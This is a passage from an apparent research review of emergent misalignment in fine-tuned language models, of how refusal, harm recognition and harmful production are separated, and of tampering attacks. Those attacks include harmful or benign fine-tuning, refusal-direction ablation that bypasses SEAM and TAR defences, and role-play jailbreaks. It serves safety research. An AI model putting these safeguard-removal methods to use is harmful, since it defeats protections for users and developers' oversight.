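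Timing also mattered. Removing the subspace only after fine-tuning eliminated about a third of the misalignment. The model may express the rest in other ways, or the later intervention may be weaker. When Nadaf blocked changes along the subspace in the weights instead of the activations, misalignment stayed at 26.6 per cent, so the weight changes that activate a direction evidently don't have to lie along it.

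The subspaces from the four subjects had an overlap of 0.51, about 657 times what chance would give. This is less impressive than it looks, because all four came from the same contrast between reckless and cautious speakers and so should have a good deal in common. A contrast between formal and casual styles gave an even higher overlap of 0.80. Nadaf's better evidence against a purely stylistic reading is that the shared persona subspace had an overlap of only 0.18 with the style subspace.

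The character explanation also predicts that bad advice on several subjects will do more damage than the same amount on one, because it is stronger evidence about the speaker's character. Nadaf's results on this are inconclusive. Training on four subjects together produced 26.9 per cent misaligned answers, compared with an average of 15.4 per cent for one, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15). A finer measure, the probability of a fixed set of misaligned answers, showed a small extra effect from combining subjects, but the effect reversed when Nadaf subtracted the change in the probability of aligned answers.

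### Where the character comes from

Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had already been through post-training, so Nadaf's experiment can't show whether the subspace formed then or during pretraining. Work with sparse autoencoders provides some evidence that it formed during pretraining. Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on pretraining text, and its features still identified what changed in the fine-tuned models. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text linked to their features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. But such a match doesn't show that the model needed to read that text to form the feature.

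### When the directions diverge

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the idea of a single misalignment direction. In the medical, financial and sports datasets, a user asks for advice and the assistant gives it, but insecure code has a different format. Li and colleagues therefore rewrote datasets in a different format while keeping their content. For example, they turned a false answer about who can donate blood into a function that returned the same false answer. Changing the format reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5 per cent.

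They also used Soligo and colleagues' method to compute misalignment directions for two 32-billion-parameter models. One of their datasets contains only unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and no harmful advice.

| Training data compared | What differs | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice and unpopular tastes (Qwen) | Subject | 0.80 |
| Medical and financial advice (Olmo) | Subject | 0.77 |
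| Medical advice and the same advice as code (Qwen) | Format | 0.46 |
| Financial advice and insecure code (Olmo) | Both | 0.18 |
| Medical advice and insecure code (Olmo) | Both | −0.04 |
| Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code (Qwen) | Both | −0.12 |

Changing the format shifted the direction more than changing the subject did. For example, the direction for bad medical advice was more similar to the direction for a taste for bad music than to the direction for the same medical advice written as code.

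Noise could explain some of the low values. Models trained on code misbehave less often, which leaves fewer misaligned answers to average, and a poorly estimated direction will look unlike every other direction. Li and colleagues' ablation experiment reduces this worry a little. The Olmo copy trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 per cent of the time. Removing its own direction lowered that rate to 1.3 per cent, while removing the direction found in the insecure-code copy instead raised it to 15.3 per cent.

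Removing the code direction raised the rate of misaligned answers in the medical copy, which suggests that the direction carries something that restrains them. The rate should have fallen if the two copies shared a misalignment direction, and hardly changed if the code direction were irrelevant or noise. But the result comes from one pair of datasets in one model, and there was no comparison with removing a random direction, so removing almost anything at that layer might have had a similar effect.

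### How far the misbehaviour spreads

Li and colleagues also question the idea of a general change of character. They measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the average training prompt in the original model's activations, before fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, a judge tended to rate the fine-tuned models' answers to closer prompts as more evil (the rank correlation between distance and rating was −0.73 on average). Without the fine-tuning, there was almost no relationship. The correlations were calculated over groups of up to 20 prompts at the best-performing layer, which makes them look stronger than they would for single prompts.

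For the advice datasets, but not for insecure code, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, and open-ended questions leave more room for bad behaviour. Zhang and colleagues used a different method and got a compatible result. They found that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning partly predicted how misaligned its answer would be afterwards.

Li and colleagues then compared fine-tuned models with models that had simply been told to be evil. Misbehaviour declined with distance in the fine-tuned models, with an average correlation of −0.75. The average was −0.08 in the instructed models, which were more evil overall. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to an evil persona.

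That rules out a complete switch, but Wang and colleagues' explanation doesn't depend on one. Fine-tuning could strengthen a persona feature most on prompts that resemble the training data and only slightly on others. Measuring the toxic persona feature on prompts at different distances from the training data would test this. The instructed models are also an uneven comparison, because their average combines correlations that range from −0.66 in Olmo to 0.69 in Gemma.

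Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, are even more sceptical. In their experiments, a difference in answer length accounted for most of the almost immediate drop in misalignment that a few good examples seemed to produce. After correcting for length, they could repeatedly make the same model misaligned and then aligned again. They found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment.

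### Misalignment from the prompt alone

A model can become broadly misaligned without any change to its weights. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put eight pieces of risky financial or sports advice into the prompt of Gemini 3.1 Pro and then asked it questions from a broad set of 64. The rate of misaligned answers was 30.0 percentage points higher for finance and 31.6 for sports when they presented the advice as demonstrations of how an assistant answers, but it stayed below 1 per cent when they presented the advice as documents to consult.

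Some of the 64 questions were about money or physical risk. When Liu and colleagues removed these and other closely related questions, the finance figures were still 28.6 per cent for demonstrations and 1.1 per cent for documents.

Whether Gemini became broadly misaligned depended on whether it treated the harmful advice as behaviour to continue. Harmful documents also led to broad misalignment when the prompt asked the model to continue in the same style, but continuing from safe documents did not. The source of the text also mattered for Grok 4.1, which continued harmful advice from its own earlier turns but largely ignored the same advice from a software tool. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no difference between the two sources.

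These results support part of the character explanation. Gemini's existing weights must be able to turn a few bad answers into general misbehaviour, and the bad answers have this effect mainly when they are evidence of how the assistant behaves. But Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary instruction-following would produce the same pattern, because a model that continues the style of reckless examples will also give reckless answers.

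It's also unclear whether prompts and fine-tuning act on the same direction. A steering experiment by Liu and colleagues gave a negative result. After fine-tuning, misbehaviour declines with distance from the fine-tuning data, but when Li and colleagues used eight evil answers as demonstrations instead, it didn't decline and, if anything, increased.

### How much of the convergence is format?

Most of the evidence for a single direction comes from datasets of one format. Haseeb and Tahir's evidence for shared heads comes entirely from Turner and colleagues' three advice datasets. Nadaf used only the same three datasets for another result, which found that the three kinds of training changed activations in similar ways, with a similarity of 0.90. Nadaf compared this with 0.11 for random weight changes, but random changes don't teach a model to give advice. Training on *good* medical, financial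 and sports advice would be a better control, because it would show how much of the 0.90 comes from learning to give short, confident advice of any quality.

Wang and colleagues' data are more varied, but they generated the advice on all eight subjects in the same way. The model copy trained on insecure code, which came from a different process, had the most distinctive pattern of features and misbehaviour.

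Li and colleagues' cosines roughly suggest that about two-thirds of the convergence in Qwen disappears when the format changes. Squaring a cosine gives the share of one direction's squared length that lies along the other. That share is 64 per cent for two subjects in the same format (0.80²) and 21 per cent for one subject in two formats (0.46²). Each figure comes from one pair of datasets, and noise in the code directions would make the two-thirds estimate too high.

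Some shared structure does seem to survive the change. A cosine of 0.46 is more than 30 times the value typical of random directions in a model of this size. Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona feature active in every misaligned copy of GPT-4o they examined, including the one trained on code. Subtracting related features made that copy behave better. In Nadaf's experiments, combining code with another subject had no extra effect on the finer measure, although combining finance with sports did. But the mixture of code and finance still produced misaligned answers 41 per cent of the time, well above the average for a single subject.

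These results fit a shared core with large additions from the training format better than they fit a single misalignment direction. The core is probably easier to see in GPT-4o's features than in the mean-difference directions, because a mean difference also includes the style the model learned from the training data.

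## Whether recognition, refusal, production and misalignment depend on each other's parts

Evidence that different harms share parts within one job leaves open whether the jobs share parts with each other.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Chat formats add a few tokens to the prompt after the user's last word, to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that models refuse much less often without these tokens. It therefore compares activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt.

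The informative prompts were harmful ones that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the instruction, the harmful requests that the model answered lay closer to other harmful requests, but by the end of the prompt they lay closer to harmless requests that it also answered. The wrongly refused harmless requests also went from grouping by harm to grouping by whether the model was about to answer or refuse.

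Zhao and colleagues acknowledge another explanation for the grouping at the end of the prompt. A model may answer a harmful request because it misclassifies the request as harmless, so those activations could still represent whether the model classifies a request as harmful. Steering helps distinguish these explanations. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, but in the "Certainly" or "No" test that Park and colleagues adapted, only the harmfulness direction changed the answer. Subtracting it changed the answer about a request to make a bomb from "Certainly" to "No".

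However, adding the refusal direction also changed the answer about the bomb to "No". The direction may just make words like "No" and "Sorry" more likely, as one of the researchers suggested when a reader questioned the test. If so, it would push the model towards "No" whatever the model's judgment was. The experiment would then show that the two directions have different effects, but not that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgment unchanged.

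Harm is also hard to measure at the end of the instruction. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that in 71 of 75 pretraining runs, the token that ended the instruction explained the reading along the harm direction. If harmful prompts in a dataset tend to end differently from harmless ones, a harm direction computed at that position may partly detect punctuation.

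*HARC* reports that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B are most similar around layer 12 and then diverge. Some of that divergence could arise simply because the two directions are taken at different token positions. As a control, the paper also computed both directions from the model's answers, and each stayed aligned with its counterpart from the prompt, even in the late layers.

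Successful jailbreaks also separated the two signals. A role-play attack suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place, while an attack that reworded the request did the reverse. In the second case, the model complied even though its activations lay well along the refusal direction, so a strong refusal signal isn't enough to make the model refuse, at least at that layer.

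Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests has little effect on its internal representation of harm, so a model seems able to recognize harm without refusing. But refusal probably uses recognition, since adding the harmfulness direction to a model's activations makes it refuse.

### Pruning one ability and testing the others

Orgad and colleagues tested whether models use the same weights to answer harmful requests, refuse them, explain why they are harmful, and say whether they are harmful (detection). They had models do all four tasks, used their pruning score to find the weights for each one, then deleted one set of weights at a time and measured performance on all four.

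| Weights pruned | Harmful answers (0–1) | Refusals (%) | Harmful requests labelled harmful (%) | Harmless requests labelled harmless (%) | Quality of explanations (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | | | |
| None | 0.55 | 85 | 99 | 98 | 4.6 |
| Harmful response | 0.04 | 99 | 100 | 68 | 4.2 |
| Refusal | 0.73 | 6 | 99 | 61 | 3.0 |
| Explanation | 0.03 | 23 | 17 | 26 | 1.2 |
| **Qwen2.5-14B** | | | | | |
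| None | 0.17 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 5.0 |
| Harmful response | 0.00 | 100 | 90 | 88 | 3.9 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 4 | 63 | 100 | 3.7 |
| Explanation | 0.51 | 98 | 99 | 62 | 3.7 |
| Detection | 0.07 | 81 | 0 | 100 | 4.5 |

Pruning the harmful-response weights nearly eliminated harmful answers and left much of the ability to detect and explain harm. But most of this ability showed only when the researchers supplied the opening words of the answer. Without them, both pruned models refused almost every request for an explanation, although the unpruned Qwen had refused only 1 per cent. The pruned Qwen also refused 91 per cent of the detection questions.

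Orgad and colleagues describe refusal as a gate in front of abilities that remain largely intact, but pruning did impair those abilities in some cases. Even with the opening supplied, the pruned Llama called 32 per cent of harmless requests harmful, up from 2 per cent. Qwen's explanations got almost as bad as they did when the researchers pruned the weights for explaining.

Pruning the weights for refusal also damaged the models' explanations. Models often answered the harmful request instead of explaining what was wrong with it. With the older method of Wei and colleagues, which removes about 2,600 times as many weights, Qwen wrote fluent but wrong explanations. It wrote that the problem with a request about pirating software was that the phrase "pirate software" was ambiguous, and that the problem with one about building a botnet was that the project would be expensive.

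The results for explanation in Llama fit badly with four separate mechanisms. Pruning the weights for explanation made the model's answers to harmful requests incoherent and ruined its detection and its explanations, but its accuracy on trivia questions fell only from 68 to 67 per cent. Llama may therefore use some of the same weights for several harm-related tasks but not for trivia. Alternatively, the weights might support long answers in general, which a test with short trivia answers wouldn't reveal.

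Detection was the hardest ability to isolate. In Llama, detection, trivia accuracy and coherence all declined together as the researchers pruned more weights, so they left it out of the comparison. In Qwen, the pruning appeared to work, but the pruned model labelled every request harmless, which would also happen if it had lost the ability to answer "yes" rather than the ability to detect harm. Qwen's average on six language benchmarks also fell from 0.66 to 0.51, and one of the six, BoolQ, consists of yes-or-no questions. Asking the pruned model whether Paris is in France would be a simple way to check.

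### A double dissociation between opposites

The clearest separation Orgad and colleagues report is the double dissociation between producing harmful answers and refusing. The weight sets overlap little (at most 0.033), which seems to support it.

But low overlap is uninformative here if the comparison uses the researchers' own refusal weights. They ranked weights by their effect on harmful answers, then took those that most support such answers as the harmful-response weights and those that most suppress them as the refusal weights, so no weight could be in both sets.

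The double dissociation has a related weakness, because answering a request and refusing it are alternatives. Suppose a model had a single dial running from "refuse" to "comply". Damage that turned the dial towards "refuse" would reduce harmful answers and leave refusal intact, and damage that turned it towards "comply" would do the opposite. Together, these results would look like evidence of two mechanisms. Studies of brain injury usually compare abilities that a patient could have in full at the same time, such as reading and recognising faces.

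Pruning still reduced harmful answers after the researchers had disabled refusal. A single mechanism controlling both refusal and harmful production can't easily explain this, so the result is better evidence for a separate production mechanism than the double dissociation is.

### Where in the network each job happens

If refusal is a gate, disabling a few neighbouring layers should open it. Orgad and colleagues tested this by pruning only the refusal weights within a run of consecutive layers. They started with half the model and narrowed the range as long as the harmfulness score stayed within 0.05 of the score from pruning the refusal weights in every layer. They decided in advance that a gate should occupy no more than a quarter of the layers.

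| Model | Layers that reproduce the loss of refusal | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 of 32 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6 of 48 | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7 of 64 | 11% |

These layers lie around the middle of each model or somewhat later. For harmful responses, however, pruning half of the layers was enough in Llama but not in the Qwen models. In Llama, pruning the first 16 layers lowered the harmfulness score from 0.67 to 0.41, close to the 0.35 reached by pruning all 32, but pruning the last 16 had no effect.

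The comparison is uneven because the researchers ran the refusal search with Wei and colleagues' method, which uses a far larger set of weights. If those weights are spread evenly across Llama's layers, five layers contain roughly 400 times as many as the whole harmful-response set. A few layers may be enough for refusal partly because the researchers damaged each one so heavily. Repeating the search with their smaller refusal set would show whether refusal is still so localised.

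### Pruning emergent misalignment before it appears

Orgad and colleagues also looked for weights behind emergent misalignment, using the three datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. In each domain they kept 1,000 examples for finding weights and 5,000 for fine-tuning. The procedure had four steps:

1. Fine-tune an ordinary copy of the model on the 5,000 examples.
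2. Have that copy answer the 1,000 held-out prompts, and score the weights on its answers.
3. Prune the highest-scoring weights from the *original* model, again protecting those that matter for ordinary tasks.
4. Fine-tune the pruned model on the 5,000 examples and ask it general questions.

An answer counted as emergent misalignment only if it was misaligned, coherent and outside the training domain. For example, a finance model's recommendation of a reckless investment did not count, because the model had been trained to give such advice.

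Pruning the identified weights substantially reduced emergent misalignment in every combination of model and domain, while pruning random weights did not. In most cases, pruning the weights found in one domain also reduced the misalignment caused by training on another. The sets of weights for the three domains overlapped more with each other than with a set found using trivia questions.

The pruned models still learned the narrow behaviour. Models answered the same 1,000 prompts that had supplied the pruning data, and a judge rated how strongly their answers showed the behaviour on a scale from 0 to 10. Models without fine-tuning averaged at most 0.54. Fine-tuned models scored about equally high with or without pruning.

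This shows that a model can learn to give bad advice on one subject without becoming broadly misaligned, even if ordinary fine-tuning rarely produces that result. Nadaf's experiment separated the two less cleanly, because the model also stopped learning the bad advice.

The evidence that domains share weights is limited, like much of the work on misalignment directions, because all three datasets consist of short, confident advice. Li and colleagues rewrote such advice as code and found no general misalignment direction that transferred between their fine-tuned models, so some of the shared weights may encode the format of the advice. Insecure code would be the obvious test, but Orgad and colleagues left it out because, in the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, training on it causes emergent misalignment only in versions specialised for coding.

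### Complying with harm and misbehaving unasked

Harmful compliance and emergent misalignment do not appear to be the same mechanism, though both produce harmful text. Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights for harmful responses from models, then fine-tuned the models on each kind of bad advice. The pruning reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by much less than pruning the weights found for misalignment itself.

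The two sets of weights are therefore not interchangeable. The number of weights can't fully explain the difference, because for two of the three domains in Llama the researchers used the same cutoffs as for harmful responses. Part of the difference may arise because they chose the misalignment cutoffs to reduce misalignment and the harmful-response cutoffs to reduce harmful answers.

Fine-tuning also complicates the comparison because it can partly undo pruning. Training on 30 harmful examples restored much of the pruned models' ability to give harmful answers. Training on thousands of examples of bad advice might similarly rebuild whatever the harmful-response weights had supplied, so emergent misalignment could appear even if it needs that component. Testing the same models on harmful requests after the bad-advice training could show whether this happened. The researchers also don't report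 whether pruning the misalignment weights affects harmful compliance, which is needed to establish a double dissociation.

In Betley and colleagues' behavioural tests, insecure-code models misbehaved broadly but still mostly refused harmful requests, while jailbroken models complied with such requests without misbehaving broadly. Together with the pruning results, this contrast makes it unlikely that broad misalignment and compliance with harmful requests have one common cause. They may still share some parts, because pruning the harmful-response weights sometimes reduced misalignment.

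### When a model unlearns refusal in one domain

Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, seem at first to contradict this separation. They collected a model's own refusals in one domain and used negative preference optimisation to make those refusals less likely. The model never saw a harmful answer during this training. They did this separately for cybersecurity and for a domain they call safety, which covers requests related to public safety, and then measured refusal in seven domains. The table gives five of these, with the refusal rate for harmless questions in the last column:

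| Refusals (%) | Cybersecurity | Safety | Bias | Toxicity | Privacy | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral-7B** | | | | | | |
| Original | 67 | 94 | 97 | 100 | 28 | 42 |
| Cybersecurity refusals unlearned | 6 | 64 | 95 | 99 | 28 | 45 |
| Safety refusals unlearned | 10 | 37 | 40 | 97 | 10 | 35 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | | | | | | |
| Original | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 32 | 52 |
| Cybersecurity refusals unlearned | 10 | 91 | 95 | 100 | 32 | 47 |
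| Safety refusals unlearned | 13 | 18 | 62 | 71 | 25 | 11 |

Unlearning cybersecurity refusals had little effect on other domains, except that it reduced Mistral's safety refusals. Unlearning safety refusals affected many other domains. In Mistral, it reduced cybersecurity refusals proportionally more than safety refusals.

Part of this asymmetry probably comes from the choice of domains. The safety prompts came from four general benchmarks, and a language model sorted them into the safety category, so they may cover a much wider range than the cybersecurity prompts. For Qwen, the researchers also trained the whole model on safety but only small add-on matrices on cybersecurity, which makes the two rows hard to compare.

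Mushtaq and colleagues propose an activation-based explanation for where the loss of refusal spread. At layer 5 of Mistral, the main direction for cybersecurity prompts was most similar to the activations for safety prompts, while the direction for safety prompts overlapped with every other domain. This matches the observed spread. But they computed each direction from one domain's prompts without matched harmless ones, so it may represent subject matter or style rather than refusal. With only two target domains, the prediction also had few chances to fail.

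However, domains that share a refusal mechanism by default can evidently be separated, at least partly, with enough training. When the researchers added examples of refusals in the other domains to the safety training, Mistral's refusal rate for cybersecurity returned to 70 per cent, slightly above where it started. Its refusal rate for bias rose from 40 to only 57 per cent.

### Emergent misalignment or a shared refusal?

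Mushtaq and colleagues call the spread emergent misalignment, but they measured only whether models refused. Their test for bias was whether a model declined questions about religion, which it could answer without prejudice. In Qwen, safety unlearning also reduced refusals of harmless questions from 52 to 11 per cent, which suggests that the model became less likely to refuse in general. The experiment didn't show any model giving harmful advice in reply to an innocent question.

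The better explanation is that several domains share much of one refusal mechanism, as the evidence on refusal directions suggests, and that the training weakened it. If so, the unlearned models resemble Betley and colleagues' jailbroken models more than their misaligned ones.

The eight behaviours in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* can help test whether unlearning refusal caused broad misalignment or only weakened refusal. For four of them, including dangerous content and abuse, refusing counts as good behaviour, so a loss of refusal alone could raise the misalignment rate. For the other four (hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination), a judge compares the answer with a reference and excludes refusals. Broad misalignment should therefore make both groups worse, while weakened refusal should mostly affect the first.

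Zhao and colleagues suggest that emergent misalignment may arise because fine-tuning acts on refusal signals common to many domains, while representations of harm are more specific to each category. This could explain why models trained to accept one kind of harmful request start accepting others. It doesn't explain the misbehaviour that follows training on bad advice, because Wang and colleagues also produced that misbehaviour in a helpful-only model, which had no refusal training.

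## What sharing implies for removing harmful behaviour and keeping it removed

A developer who removes harmful behaviour from a model wants the removal to cover every kind of harm, spare harmless abilities and last. Whether harms share parts affects all three aims:

| | If harms share a part | If each harm has its own parts |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | One edit weakens many harms | Each harm needs its own edit |
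| Recovery | One repair can bring back many harms | A repair brings back only the harm it targets |
| Side effects | Any harmless topic that uses the shared part suffers | The damage stays close to the edited category |

Harmful behaviours that are removed together don't necessarily return together. Suppose a model needs the same component to write malware and hate speech, and a developer deletes it. Someone then fine-tunes the model on malware until it writes malware again. Hate speech also returns if the training rebuilds the component, but stays suppressed if the model learns to write malware without it. So although removal transferred between categories in the pruning experiments, we can't infer from this whether recovery would too.

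Refusal seems to be largely shared between harms, but the facts that each harm requires seem to be largely separate. Strengthening refusal should therefore protect against many harms, but that protection should be easy to undo for all of them at once. Removing facts should protect only against the harms that require them.

### Pruned models after further training

Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned their pruned models on 30 harmful examples, then retested them on harmful requests. They describe the recovery of harmful behaviour as large in the main text and partial in an appendix. Both descriptions fit because many answers regained the form of a harmful answer but not its content.

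StrongREJECT scores often didn't reflect this difference. Asked for a tool that writes fake business reviews, the unpruned Llama produced a full specification (0.95) after the same fine-tuning, while the pruned one gave little more than a name and a one-sentence description (0.81). Asked for a poem praising a genocide, the pruned model condemned the genocide instead, but its poem still scored higher (0.47) than the unpruned model's praise (0.36).

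They therefore had another model rate each answer's usefulness to a malicious user from 1 to 10. The median was 9 for all three unpruned models. The pruned models received more scores of 1 to 4, so pruning still made their answers less useful after the fine-tuning.

Thirty examples can't supply the knowledge needed for malware, privacy violation and several other harms, so most of that knowledge must have survived the pruning. The quick recovery would make sense if pruning had disabled a shared component that is easy to rebuild. But the results are averages over several harms, and if the 30 examples also covered several harms, they could have restored each one separately. Fine-tuning a pruned model on malware alone and then testing it on hate speech would show whether one repair restores both.

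Harmless fine-tuning can also make a model more harmful, because it weakens refusal. This table compares StrongREJECT scores on HEx-PHI requests before and after such training, with no jailbreak:

| | Unpruned, before | Unpruned, after | Pruned, before | Pruned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.026 | 0.300 | 0.004 | 0.036 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.088 | 0.204 | 0.011 | 0.083 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.095 | 0.224 | 0.013 | 0.153 |

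After harmless fine-tuning, the pruned models were 88, 59 and 32 per cent less harmful than the unpruned ones. The 32 per cent figure, for the larger Qwen, overstates how durable pruning was, because the harmfulness score rose about as much in the pruned model (0.14) as in the unpruned one (0.13). In Llama, pruning prevented most of the increase.

Remaining harmful ability alone doesn't explain the difference between the models. The pruned Llama scored higher for harmfulness than the smaller pruned Qwen under the combined attack, but it was less harmful after harmless fine-tuning. It probably still refused most requests.

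### The cost to harmless questions about money

Standard benchmarks can miss damage to a model's performance on harmless topics that resemble harmful ones. Orgad and colleagues tested for this damage with ordinary questions about financial advice, a subject on which models learn to refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading.

| Responses to harmless financial questions (%) | Long answers | Apologies | Refusals |
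|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unpruned | 86.4 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pruned | 12.1 | 0.0 | 70.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, unpruned | 98.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, pruned | 93.3 | 73.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, unpruned | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, pruned | 89.7 | 45.9 | 0.5 |

The pruned Llama became nearly useless for these questions, although its accuracy on trivia fell only slightly. The Qwen models usually still answered, often after apologising, and some answers became slightly less coherent.

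Orgad and colleagues argue that the pruned weights are tied to subjects the models have learned to refuse, so pruning also worsens answers to harmless questions on those subjects. That fits the prediction for a shared part. But separate parts could produce the same result if the harmful examples used for pruning included financial crime, because the researchers would have pruned weights specific to finance. A cleaner test would be to find the weights using hate speech alone and then ask the pruned model about pensions. If it refused, the damage would have to come from something hate speech and finance share.

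The researchers also suggest that larger model size can both help and hinder targeted edits. Harmful answers are easier to separate from trivia in larger models, but if the harms also share more of their parts, an edit aimed at one is more likely to affect all of them. The evidence is mainly about the separation from trivia, because the researchers didn't compare the sharing between harm categories at different model sizes.

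### Whether tampering with one category reopens others

In the most direct test, Microsoft (2026) found that training on a single, fairly mild request for misinformation made 15 open models more willing to answer harmful requests. One of them, GPT-OSS-20B, became more permissive in every category of the SorryBench benchmark.

One request about misinformation contains almost nothing about weapons or harassment, so the training must have changed something that the categories share, and the obvious candidate is refusal. The result doesn't show that retraining one kind of harmful answer would restore the others after a developer had removed them all, because these were intact models that already had the knowledge and ability to answer.

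Other tampering has had narrower effects. When Mushtaq and colleagues trained Mistral to stop refusing cybersecurity requests, its refusals of toxic and privacy-violating requests hardly changed. This may be partly because Microsoft's training rewarded detailed compliance, whereas Mushtaq and colleagues only made particular refusals less likely.

Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't affect all categories equally either. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined many fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B. In both families, answers about copyright became safer on average. In many categories, the differences between copies were larger than the average change. If safety depended on one shared setting, every category should have moved in the same direction.

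The training data could explain some of this unevenness. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) compared six fine-tuning methods on ten safety categories in four models. After fine-tuning with the two most effective methods, three of the models were unsafe in similar categories, which the paper attributes to the content of the harmful dataset. A shared loss of refusal could raise harmfulness in every category, while the training examples determine which categories it rises in most.

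Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the data aren't harmful. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Offset Learning* that harmful fine-tuning and the kinds of harmless fine-tuning that damage safety teach the same change, from refusing to complying. They substantially weakened the safeguards of three models without using any explicitly harmful examples. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service therefore can't rely on screening customers' data for harmful content.

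### Training models to resist tampering

Developers have tried to make safeguards last by anticipating the fine-tuning that would remove them. Two well-known methods date from 2024. One is circuit breakers, the activation-based method that Zhang and colleagues also used for unlearning. The other, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), rehearses the attack during training. At each step, it makes a copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy on harmful answers for a few steps, and measures the result:

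> TAR loss = how strongly the fine-tuned copy prefers harmful answers to refusals, averaged over simulated attacks

The method then adjusts the original weights to reduce this loss. A second term keeps the model's predictions and activations on harmless text close to what they were. If the method works, later harmful fine-tuning can't easily restore harmful answers.

A newer method, SEAM, tries to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model. It compares the direction in which the weights would move to make harmful answers more likely with the direction that would improve harmless ones:

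> SEAM penalty = cos(gradient on harmful answers, gradient on harmless answers)

Training pushes this cosine towards −1. Each step towards harmful answers would then also be a step away from harmless ones, so an attacker would end up with a model that is bad at everything. SEAM may be hard to combine with pruning, because it deliberately links harmful and ordinary abilities, and pruning depends on their being separable.

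In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. For each model and attack, they searched for the settings that produced the highest StrongREJECT score without lowering accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, by more than a tenth. This excludes settings that make a model compliant but too damaged to be much use. Without the limit, fine-tuning cut one model's accuracy from 59 to 18 per cent.

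Every model had at least one attack that raised its score above 0.74, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences. Three of the eight-billion-parameter models illustrate the range:

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Highest score after tampering | MMLU-Pro before tampering |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0.88 | about 0.45 |
| CRL, an extension of circuit breakers | 0.87 | about 0.45 |
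| TAR | 0.76 | about 0.18 |

TAR's modest gain came with a very large loss of ordinary ability. About 8 points of the drop in exam accuracy came from failing to give answers in the right format, and the rest from wrong answers. CRL helped somewhat against accidental damage, lowering the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but made no difference to the average after malicious attacks. The original circuit breakers didn't noticeably reduce harmfulness after tampering.

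Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models. None withstood full-strength attacks while preserving the model's ability. Against a much weaker attack, in which only a small part of the training data was harmful, carefully tuning one defence, Booster, lowered Qwen3-8B's score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences may therefore protect against a small amount of harmful training data even though they fail against a determined attacker.

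Developers of such defences tend to report much better results than these. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred.

Alignment training had no consistent effect on tamper resistance in the benchmark, though an effect might be expected because the training seems to concentrate harmful answers in fewer weights. After tampering, post-trained Qwen3 models were generally less harmful than their base versions, but the instruction-tuned Llama 3 models were generally more harmful than theirs.

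### Bypassing the safeguard without training

Even a model that resists fine-tuning may have a weak point if its safeguard depends on a shared refusal mechanism. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested this by removing a refusal direction from models trained with SEAM or TAR. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered on one benchmark:

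| Safeguard | No attack | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 13 | 85 |
| SEAM | 2 | 73 |
| TAR | 5 | 26 |

In the last column, a request counts as answered if any of 96 versions of the edit succeeded. With one version chosen in advance, the figure was still 58 per cent for SEAM but only 6 per cent for TAR. A single edit therefore undid much of SEAM's protection, although SEAM was designed to resist an attack that takes far more compute. TAR held up better, though the *TamperBench* results suggest this may be partly because the model lost some ordinary ability.

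Kuo and colleagues conclude that these safeguards suppress harmful answers without removing the knowledge behind them. Adding the same edit to the defence's training lowered the success of such attacks by 10 to 20 per cent, so defenders who know about the edit can partly counter them.

Pruning still reduces harmful answers when refusal is disabled, but further training can undo much of its effect. Orgad and colleagues present their results as insight into how models work, not as a ready-to-use defence.

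Other defences work during fine-tuning. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) describes one for code models in which the fine-tuning objective includes a preference for refusal. A company can use such a method when customers fine-tune a model on its servers, but can't impose it on someone who has downloaded the weights.

### Removing knowledge instead of willingness

If willingness to answer harmful requests is largely shared across kinds of harm and easy to restore, a lasting safeguard may have to remove something that takes longer to relearn, such as hazardous facts. Those facts differ between harms, so developers would have to remove them one subject at a time and would lose the main advantage of a shared mechanism.

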